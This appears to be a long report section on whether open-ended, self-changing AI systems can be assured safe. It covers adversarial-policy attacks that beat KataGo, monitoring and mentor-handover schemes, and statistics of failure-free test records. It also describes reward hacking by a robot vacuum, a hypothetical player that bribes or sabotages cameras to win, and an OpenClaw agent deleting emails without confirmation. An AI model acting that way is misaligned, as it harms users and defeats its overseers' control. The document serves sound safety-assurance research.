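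If a threat changes faster than anyone can test new defences, defenders have to use either an outdated defence or an untested one. The case for a system that invents new responses as it acts is therefore stronger in cyber defence than in outbreak response. But many urgent measures, such as disconnecting an infected computer, can follow instructions that people wrote and tested in advance.

### Narrow systems that fail inside their own domain

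*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, almost every time. KataGo had this weakness even though Go seems an ideal setting for a narrow optimizer, with fixed rules and winning as the objective, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

The researchers trained an attacker program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's neural network to estimate KataGo's replies. It started with a random network and faced weak early versions of KataGo before stronger ones. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The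 researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and started again.

The next attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of look-ahead), which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

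The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

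KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker stopped working, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly, and new attackers beat the repaired program in each case. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and they built a new program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was the cause.

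| Program attacked | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91%, with a trick that used no ring |
| The same network | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, facing a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
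| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. The final defender from the nine rounds usually beat every earlier attacker, and the attacker that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits won only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. But training the attacker with the 81% win rate took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, while defending against attacks that nobody has found yet remains unsolved. They think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, though finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending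 against them in the nine-round experiment.

The pattern seen in Go also appears in quantum error correction, another narrow domain. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the attacks' success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weak spot.

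ACAS X differs from these systems in ways that matter more than its fixed objective. Its vertical table describes an encounter with five quantities, whereas Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Its designers also assumed that the other aircraft accelerates at random, so its test results don't cover a pilot who is trying to cause a collision. Within those limits, engineers can examine the system closely. Some have compressed the table into neural networks and checked mathematically, for example, that the network always issues a climb advisory when both aircraft are level and the other one is below.

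Freezing a system can make it easier for opponents to exploit. Wang and colleagues could train their attacker because its target never changed, as is common for deployed models. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates while attackers are still learning, but this would give up the stability that makes a frozen system easier to certify. Developers can also search for more weaknesses before release. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a trained game-playing agent goes wrong, without first training an attacker. Developers can make such a search as inventive as they like because it runs against a copy of the system and produces only test cases.

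## Does unpredictable output by itself rule out assurance?

Invention is safe in a search for test cases because nothing the search finds acts on the world. Sheth and colleagues worry about systems whose inventions do act on the world. They argued against vouching for such systems in a 2025 paper and revised the argument in its 2026 successor, *Position*. If they are right, the definition of open-endedness rules out assurance, and better testing would not help.

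### From novelty to failed certification

Sheth and colleagues start from the novelty condition, under which, whenever an observer stops studying a system, some later artifact will be harder to predict than the current one. They assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability, which holds for common measures such as cross-entropy. They infer that an assessor who examines a system today will always find some future artifact less likely than a nearer one, and conclude that unpredictability is "structurally part of" open-endedness. In their example, a system makes a series of scientific discoveries, some harmless and some that would help people make dangerous biological agents, and nobody can tell at the start which will come when.

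Engineers often treat a safety failure as an error or a departure from a stated objective. Sheth and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance the failures of a system that keeps going beyond its specification. In *Position* they use an estimate of risk instead:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t].

Here h(A) is the harm that artifact A does, and M_t is the observer's predictive model after t artifacts. An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some t < t′ < t\*, the risk R_t is at most ε for artifact t′ but exceeds ε for the later artifact t\*.

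Both risks are estimated at time t. Read literally, the formula describes an assessor who can already see that the later artifact is too risky and could issue a certificate that expires before that artifact arrives. The formula leaves out the more worrying case, where an artifact is estimated to be safe but turns out to be harmful.

Novelty also doesn't imply that certification will fail. Suppose a checker stops every harmful artifact before release, so that h is zero for everything released. An assessor who knows this estimates zero risk, and certification never fails, even if the artifacts become harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues concede a similar point about alignment, the agreement between a system's behaviour and human values. They write a parallel formula for alignment and acknowledge that it is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also needs a notion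 of human values.

Sheth and colleagues' other general claim is that developers face a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety. In 2025 they held that developers cannot have all three. In 2026 they made the milder claim that developers cannot maximise all three at once, and so should state openly what balance they have chosen. They also wrote that people need not fully understand safety before pursuing creativity. But they still hold that improving any two necessarily worsens the third.

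They illustrate this with OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with add-on skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The product grew faster than its security work, which also happens to software that isn't open-ended. The trade-off also isn't fixed, because a faster automatic checker lets developers release more artifacts with the same confidence, gaining speed without giving up novelty or safety.

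Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, offer a trilemma with a mathematical argument behind it. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated from outside correction, and remain as safe as it was at the start. They represent human safety standards as a probability distribution π\* over possible outputs, and the agents' parameters after t rounds as Θ_t. If the agents learn only from their own output, then

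I(π\*; Θ_t+1) ≤ I(π\*; Θ_t),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the parameters reveal about the standards. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it proves that an isolated society can't regain lost information, but not that it must lose any. To argue that the society does lose information, Wang, Li and colleagues add that agents learn from finite samples, and behaviour missing from those samples gets no reinforcement. Both arguments assume isolation. Assessors who keep inspecting and correcting the agents supply outside information, so the proof doesn't apply to a system under continuing supervision.

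### Steering an open-ended search

People who can inspect every product of a search may still be unable to steer it. Ecoffet and colleagues call what the designer wants the ideal objective, what the search rewards the explicit incentives, and what the resulting agents pursue the agent incentives. In ordinary training, the explicit incentives nearly match the ideal objective, as when a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer chooses incentives by guessing which creative forces will eventually produce something useful. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence even though its reward does not specify intelligence.

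An explicit incentive can fail to capture the designer's wish. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, for example, might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. An agent's own incentives can also diverge from the explicit one. Hunger is an agent incentive that kept people's ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues add that such gaps are sometimes welcome, since much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from pursuing more than reproduction.

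Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence from nature on whether anyone can control such a search. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia damaged its ecology without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers suggest studying the question on computers, for example by running a search for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far their results diverge. Similar results would suggest that assessors can predict at least the general character of a search's results.

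The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed their paper in *Alignment Newsletter* #115 in 2020. He expected that making open-ended search safe would be much like making reinforcement learning agents safe, but harder. If he is right, assessors can adapt existing methods. Sheth and colleagues hold that the challenges differ in kind, and they expect existing frameworks alone to fall short. The Go results give Shah's view some support, because KataGo's failures surprised experts even though its objective and parameters were fixed.

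### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The importance of unpredictability depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Hughes and colleagues describe an oracle who knows the perfect strategy in Go and looks only at how often AlphaZero's successive versions win against that strategy. The oracle finds no version novel, although a human expert would find many of them novel.

An assessor can know that a program's outputs will be valid without being able to predict what they will be. Suppose a program produces a stream of theorems, each with a machine-checked proof. A mathematician may get worse and worse at guessing the next theorem, but if the proof checker is sound, an assessor can be certain that the theorem will follow from the axioms.

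Chess is an example without a checker. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making the same moves, so programmers who build a superhuman player can't predict its every move. They can still predict that it will try to win and will usually succeed.

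The article then introduces an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In every position, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An odd move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something good, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's confidence about the result comes from knowing how each player chooses its moves.

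The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* applies this to AI systems that design their successors. Whoever approves a more intelligent successor must approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. The same is true of a regulator who approves any superhuman system in a complicated field, even one that will never learn anything new. Refusing every system with unpredictable output would therefore rule out much more than open-ended AI.

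Deep Blue is an easy case, though, because its programmers knew its fixed objective. An open-ended search may have no final objective, and a system can be unpredictable without being clever. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches in places people have difficulty following but is less competent than they are overall. Its surprises would be no more reassuring than RandomBlue's. The theorem program avoids this problem because confidence in its output rests on the checker, which works equally well however capable the search is.

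### How much surprise does the definition require?

The novelty condition requires surprise to keep rising but sets no minimum for how far. With the earlier toy loss, T − t, it rises without limit. Suppose instead that

ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t).

If t stays fixed, the loss rises with T, so the artifacts are novel. If T stays fixed, the loss falls as the observer studies more of them, so they are also learnable. The system is therefore open-ended, even though the loss never reaches 1.

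| Artifacts since the observer stopped studying | Loss T − t | Loss 1 − 2^−(T−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 |

An authority that examines the aircraft-design program only once, at the start, moves down the table as new designs appear, and its errors approach 1 under the bounded loss. An authority that studies every design as it appears stays in the top row, with a loss of 0.5.

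Periodic reassessment falls in between, and how much it helps depends on how the loss grows. If the authority catches up after every fifth design, the bounded loss climbs to 0.969 before each review, so by then the authority is nearly as badly off as if it had never reassessed the system. Under the loss T − t, the same schedule keeps the loss at 5 or below, while a one-off examination lets it grow without limit. To decide how often to reassess a system, an authority would need to know how quickly its understanding goes out of date.

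The two conditions don't imply that an assessor's errors will ever exceed a given tolerance, because both still hold when the loss is multiplied by any positive constant. If the constant is 0.001, the program is still open-ended, but the loss never reaches 0.001, even for someone who stopped studying at the beginning. An authority that could tolerate errors of that size could certify the program once and never reassess it.

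They don't imply that keeping up is enough, either. Suppose the original bounded loss is the chance of wrongly forecasting whether the next design is safe. Engineers who had studied every previous design would still be wrong half the time, which no aviation authority would accept. They would have to examine each finished design before anyone flew it, as type certification already requires. Nobody can do that for the flight controller that invents manoeuvres in the air, so unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to assurance there.

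In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give an alternative definition that offers critics a stronger premise. They conjecture that it is equivalent to the main definition under suitable conditions. The observer uses what it has learned from earlier artifacts to compress each new one into a string of binary digits, and the length of the string replaces the loss. Lengths are whole numbers, so the toy loss with its ceiling of 1 is impossible. Each additional artifact studied must shorten the string for artifact T by at least one digit, so an observer who stopped at t needs at least T − t − 1 digits to describe artifact T. An observer who stopped after the tenth aircraft design needs at least 9 digits for the twentieth and 89 for the hundredth.

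Under this version, surprise must grow without limit. But the digits measure how much there is to describe, and a theorem that takes a million digits to describe can still have a valid proof. This growth is a bigger problem for human reviewers, who have more to read each time and may eventually fall behind.

### When nobody can write down what "safe" means

The argument doesn't apply to the theorem program because people can define exactly what it means for a theorem to follow from the axioms, and a machine can check whether it does. People can rarely define and check safety this way.

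Deep Blue's programmers could settle for predicting a win because the program could do nothing except choose chess moves. A player in a real room has other options, some of which the Alignment Forum page *real is rich* lists. The player could bribe or drug the opponent, switch pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras to make it seem that the opponent cheated. The prediction that this player will win may always be correct, but it leaves out how the player wins, which an assessor would want to know.

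A checker can also certify the wrong property. For example, tests might confirm that a newly discovered method for making a dangerous pathogen works, which is what makes the discovery harmful. Sometimes the judges also know too little to verify a solution. *Strong uncontainability*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of tenth-century judges, who could not have verified the best solutions to most modern problems.

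Unpredictable output is therefore easiest to assure when it affects the world in few ways. A complete specification for a sorting program fits in one sentence: the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. A drug can affect many processes in the body, and nobody can write down everything it must not do.

Many cases lie between these two, including one that Sheth and colleagues use as evidence of unpredictability. A user told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condenses it discarded the instruction. The agent began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. But "delete nothing without confirmation" is easy to state, and a mail server could have enforced it, however unpredictable the agent was, by refusing any deletion the user had not approved.

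Such a rule covers only the hazard that somebody thought of, so the same agent could still have sent a confidential message to the wrong person. Each new kind of artifact can bring hazards that are not on the engineers' list. This is the strongest part of Sheth and colleagues' case, but how far it applies depends on the kind of novelty. Another sorting program adds no requirements, even if nobody could have predicted it, whereas a wing made from an unfamiliar material may add several.

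### Assessment that keeps pace

Most of the remedies that Sheth and colleagues propose are forms of continuing assessment. Automatic monitors that need few resources would screen every artifact and pass doubtful ones to reviewers that need more. People would help decide which artifacts the system may build on. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test the whole process as it unfolds, and benchmarks would change as the system's abilities grew. Developers would also keep updating the system's alignment training and set some rules that it must never break. Sheth and colleagues call these research directions, not complete solutions.

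They would also restrict the search, either by keeping it within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe or by giving it a budget for complexity or novelty. Such limits need not end open-endedness under the original definition, since surprise can keep rising while staying below a ceiling, as the toy loss shows. Under the compression version, a permanent cap on complexity would end open-endedness. A cap on how much each artifact may differ from the previous one is compatible with both definitions, and reviewers who keep up would have a manageable change to assess each time.

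They also propose an overseer that is itself open-ended and evolves with the system. But anyone relying on that overseer would need assurance about it too, and it would be unpredictable for the same reasons.

Developers can also treat unfamiliar events as a warning sign. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent that considers all conceivable environments. When it encounters something new, it can't rule out getting the worst possible reward from then on, so it lowers its estimate of its future reward. If the estimate falls far enough, the agent hands control to a mentor, and nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand.

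The agent hands over to the mentor for this reason on only a constant number of steps, however long it runs. It also lets the mentor act for exploration, on an expected O(T^(2/3) log T) of the first T steps. With the unknown constant factor set to 1, that is about 14% of the first million steps and 2% of the first billion. The scheme needs a mentor who can cope with situations that are new to the agent and perhaps to the mentor as well. The scheme responds to unfamiliar events, so it might not catch the harm in something the agent has just invented.

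Safety engineers have begun to adapt safety cases to systems that change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for evolving systems, based on the principle that any update may invalidate earlier evidence. Developers compare each new version with the last, set alert thresholds for its performance, keep dated evidence traceable to earlier versions, and keep a way to undo the update. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework in which the safety argument changes along with an autonomous system. Comparing versions works best when both do the same job, but a discovery system's new product may have no predecessor to compare it with.

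Some researchers think that open-endedness makes systems safer. Sheth and colleagues discuss one such view, that groups of agents may come to cooperate without central control. They respond that cooperation in controlled settings may not carry over to long, loosely constrained runs, and that groups can also amplify failures.

Open-ended methods may make AI more robust. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that agents trained on a growing range of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but warn that the same adaptability can make failures harder to predict once a system evolves beyond the conditions in which people tested it. This warning applies most clearly to systems that keep learning in use. Developers can train an agent in an open-ended way, freeze it, and test it like any other fixed system, although the attacks on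 Go programs show how much such tests can miss.

The remaining objections are that limits on open-ended systems may be unenforceable, or so strict that they destroy the benefits, and that caution will delay useful science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis, not broad restrictions, and that this analysis could prevent both harmful failures and a rush to overregulate. Their reply answers the objection about delay but not the one about enforcement. If nobody can enforce limits on a system, that is a reason to keep it out of aircraft and hospitals, even if laboratories keep using it for research.

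## Why can't a test record vouch for a system that keeps changing?

To keep up with a changing system, assessors need evidence about each version. The most obvious evidence is a record of use without failure, but for the strictest safety targets, such a record would take far too long to collect even if the system never changed.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls as λ rises and reaches 5% when

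λ = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate were above 3/n per hour, it would have less than a 5% chance of running for n hours without a failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the limit is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test record alone can't show that.

Aviation has a much stricter target. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based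 Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft probably has many systems that could cause one.

By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, one copy would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would need about 340. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same 3-billion-hour figure from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

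In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to measure the failure rate accurately.

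Butler and Finelli, who repeated the argument in a 1993 journal article, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this with a program from an earlier experiment and found that testers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Even if the program handled only one input a minute and tests ran 1,000 times faster than real use, finding the last bug would take 42 years.

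The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to measure events as rare as the target failure rate, which is the problem the shortcut was meant to avoid.

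Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion. Strong prior evidence would help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers had evidence that strong. By similar reasoning, if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, its chance of succeeding in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the method still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh.

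In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held. They stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on how much dependability engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked its results was correct.

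Civil aviation authorities avoid the problem by accepting evidence that developers followed demanding practices, instead of asking for a measured software failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this evidence falls far short of the one-in-a-billion requirement, which remains in place. Daniels and Tudor think the authorities are right to reject the statistics, because a program either contains a given defect or doesn't, and it won't wear out like a metal part. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody knows which inputs will trigger the remaining defects, or when, and that probability is the natural way to express this uncertainty. Neither side thinks a feasible test record can show that software meets the target.

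### How change breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule holds only if the system stays the same, the conditions stay the same, and the outcome of one hour doesn't affect the next. An open-ended system in operation can violate all three requirements at once.

Daniels and Tudor point out that after any software change, testers must start over unless they can justify keeping the old data. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Only another long failure-free run can rule that out. If copies of a system also learn separately in use, they soon stop being identical, so engineers can no longer add their hours of operation together, and each system has only its own short record. Butler and Finelli add that when the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point of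 interest, which takes more testing than estimating a constant rate.

Changed conditions can invalidate the record of a program that has not changed. Daniels and Tudor imagine software that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. The Go program KataGo had played humans since 2019 before researchers trained an opponent that beat it almost every time. An open-ended system may also change its own conditions, because a new ability leads people to give it new kinds of work.

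Test results are not independent when a system's internal state carries over from one hour to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose counter works correctly 65,535 times and overflows on the following run. An AI agent that accumulates memories has a far more complicated internal state. The environment can also link failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that makes a self-driving car make several mistakes in a row. They found that if an assessor has enough doubt about independence, additional failure-free tests can eventually lower the confidence that the assessor can justify, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that conditions have been easy.

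### A thousand copies, updated every day

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an AI system around the clock and updates all of them every day. Each version runs for a total of 24,000 hours before the next replaces it. If a version has no failures in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3/24,000 per hour, or 1.25 failures in 10,000 hours. That is 125,000 times the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours.

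| Time the company keeps one version | Clean hours | 95% upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 4.2 in a million |
| 1 year | 8.8 million | 3.4 in 10 million |
| 340 years | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

After ten years without a failure, the company has a record covering 3,650 versions and nearly 88 million hours. That record shows that the versions' average failure rate is below about 3.4 per 100 million hours. The average applies to tomorrow's version only if that version comes from the same process and resembles the earlier ones in whatever matters for safety.

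Testing each version in simulation before release would help. To simulate 3 billion hours in a day, the company would need to run 125,000 simulations at once, each at 1,000 times real speed. A well-funded developer might manage that for a simple controller. But the result would only be as reliable as the simulator, and engineers build simulators around the behaviour and conditions they already know about.

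### Reasoning from the least favourable belief

Bayesian statistics lets assessors count evidence other than the test record through a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The test results then update those probabilities. Most assessors cannot justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend a single claim, such as being 90% sure that an emergency shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 "demands" (occasions when it is needed).

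Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial claims. It considers every prior that fits the claim and uses the one that gives the worst result. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes this prior for the shutdown example. The prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value the claim allows, and the other 10% at whichever higher failure probability makes the result worst.

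Before any tests, that higher value is certain failure, so the expected chance of failure is about 1 in 10. After 10,000 demands without a failure, certain failure is no longer credible. The most damaging value is now about 2 in 10,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough to give the system a fair chance of passing the tests. The expected chance of failure drops to about 1.04 in 10,000. A modest test can lower the expected chance this much because the assessor already had good grounds for the 90% claim.

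An assessor who assumes less about a system before testing it needs a longer failure-free record to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that a system will handle the next 46. With a common textbook prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only three coarse facts from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. They also repeat a warning from earlier research that, after a failure and a fix, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start again from zero.

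Recent work on the method has focused mostly on self-driving cars. US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference cuts this to 69 million, but only if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Most of the evidence for the car's safety would then have to come from before the road test.

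### Carrying a record across a change

The most useful result for changing systems is a way to keep using part of an old test record. It requires an argument that the new version, or the new setting, is no worse than the old one. Many industries reason this way informally. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

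Littlewood and colleagues turned the claim into a probability, c, that the new system is no more likely to fail than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new one, before any tests, is

1 − (1 − p)c.

Suppose the old system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and engineers are 99% sure that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement's chance of failing on a demand is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the replacement is worse, since it could then fail every time.

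Even if engineers are certain that a new system is better than the old one, they can't simply use their beliefs about the old one as the starting point for interpreting the new one's test results. That would make their assessment too optimistic, because a system that has improved from terrible to merely bad may pass tests that a terrible one would have failed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter. Its operators want to make a safety claim about the same car in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, with rain, darkness or heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to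 claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for summer.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding a record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more clean summer scenarios would. On average, then, each of the earlier winter scenarios counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because they don't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work.

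*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, considers both new software versions and new cities. In its example, version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, and an assessor is 80% confident that version B is safer than A. Version B can still need significantly more testing before the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met its engineering target, but has only the weaker belief that B improved on A.

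A failure can require even more new evidence than an update. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's plan. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the assessor records only that it failed, restoring confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. If the assessor distinguishes missed hazards from false alarms, it takes about 10 trillion. Under a weaker assumption about how rare each kind of mistake can be, no number of correct decisions is enough. Unless the method is extended to account for change, these results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

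### Staged release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety only by deploying it on a large scale, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. Developers usually start small. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes pilots in restricted areas, often with a safety driver on board, followed by paid services over a wider area. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026.

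Bishop and colleagues give this practice a mathematical basis. They ask how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted level, rather than whether the car meets its lifetime target. They call that remaining distance the confidence horizon. Each accident-free stage extends the horizon, which justifies a larger next stage.

Their own calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, but Littlewood and Strigini's simpler formula shows the idea. After an accident-free period t₀, the chance of no accident over a further period t, the horizon, is t₀/(t₀ + t). For that chance to be at least 90%, t can be at most one ninth of t₀. A fleet with one accident-free year therefore has a horizon of about 41 days. If those days pass without an accident, the next horizon is 45 days. If the operator doubles the number of cars, the fleet uses up the first horizon in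 about 20 days, so the operator has to match the growth of the fleet to the growth of the record.

Staged release suits a system that stays the same while its use expands. An update that resets the operating record to zero also resets the horizon. After one day of use, a new version has a horizon of 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the company in the earlier example would replace it at that point. The first stage of each release also has no operating record, so people who share the road with the first cars are relying on the engineering argument alone.

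### The claim an open-ended system can't easily make

The formula for replacement systems depends heavily on the claim that the new version is "no worse" than the old one. Suppose, very generously, that an old version is known to fail once in a billion hours. If each hour counts as one demand, the worst-case method gives the number of failure-free hours a new version needs before its expected failure rate falls to 2 in a billion. The last column assumes the fleet of a thousand copies.

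| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 million | 154 days |
| 99.9% | 370,000 | 15 days |
| 99.99% | 37,000 | 1.5 days |

This is far less than billions of hours, and with enough confidence that a new version is no worse, even frequent updates begin to look feasible. But the engineers need that confidence for each update, before the new version has any record of its own. If every daily update has a 99.99% chance of being no worse, independently of the others, there is still a 3.6% chance that at least one update in a year makes the system worse.

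After an ordinary repair, engineers can point to the few lines they changed and explain why nothing else depends on them, and they can use weather statistics to account for a change of season. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing designs in small steps because more novel designs carry a greater risk of unforeseen behaviour. They also point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that a tiny change can have a large effect. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

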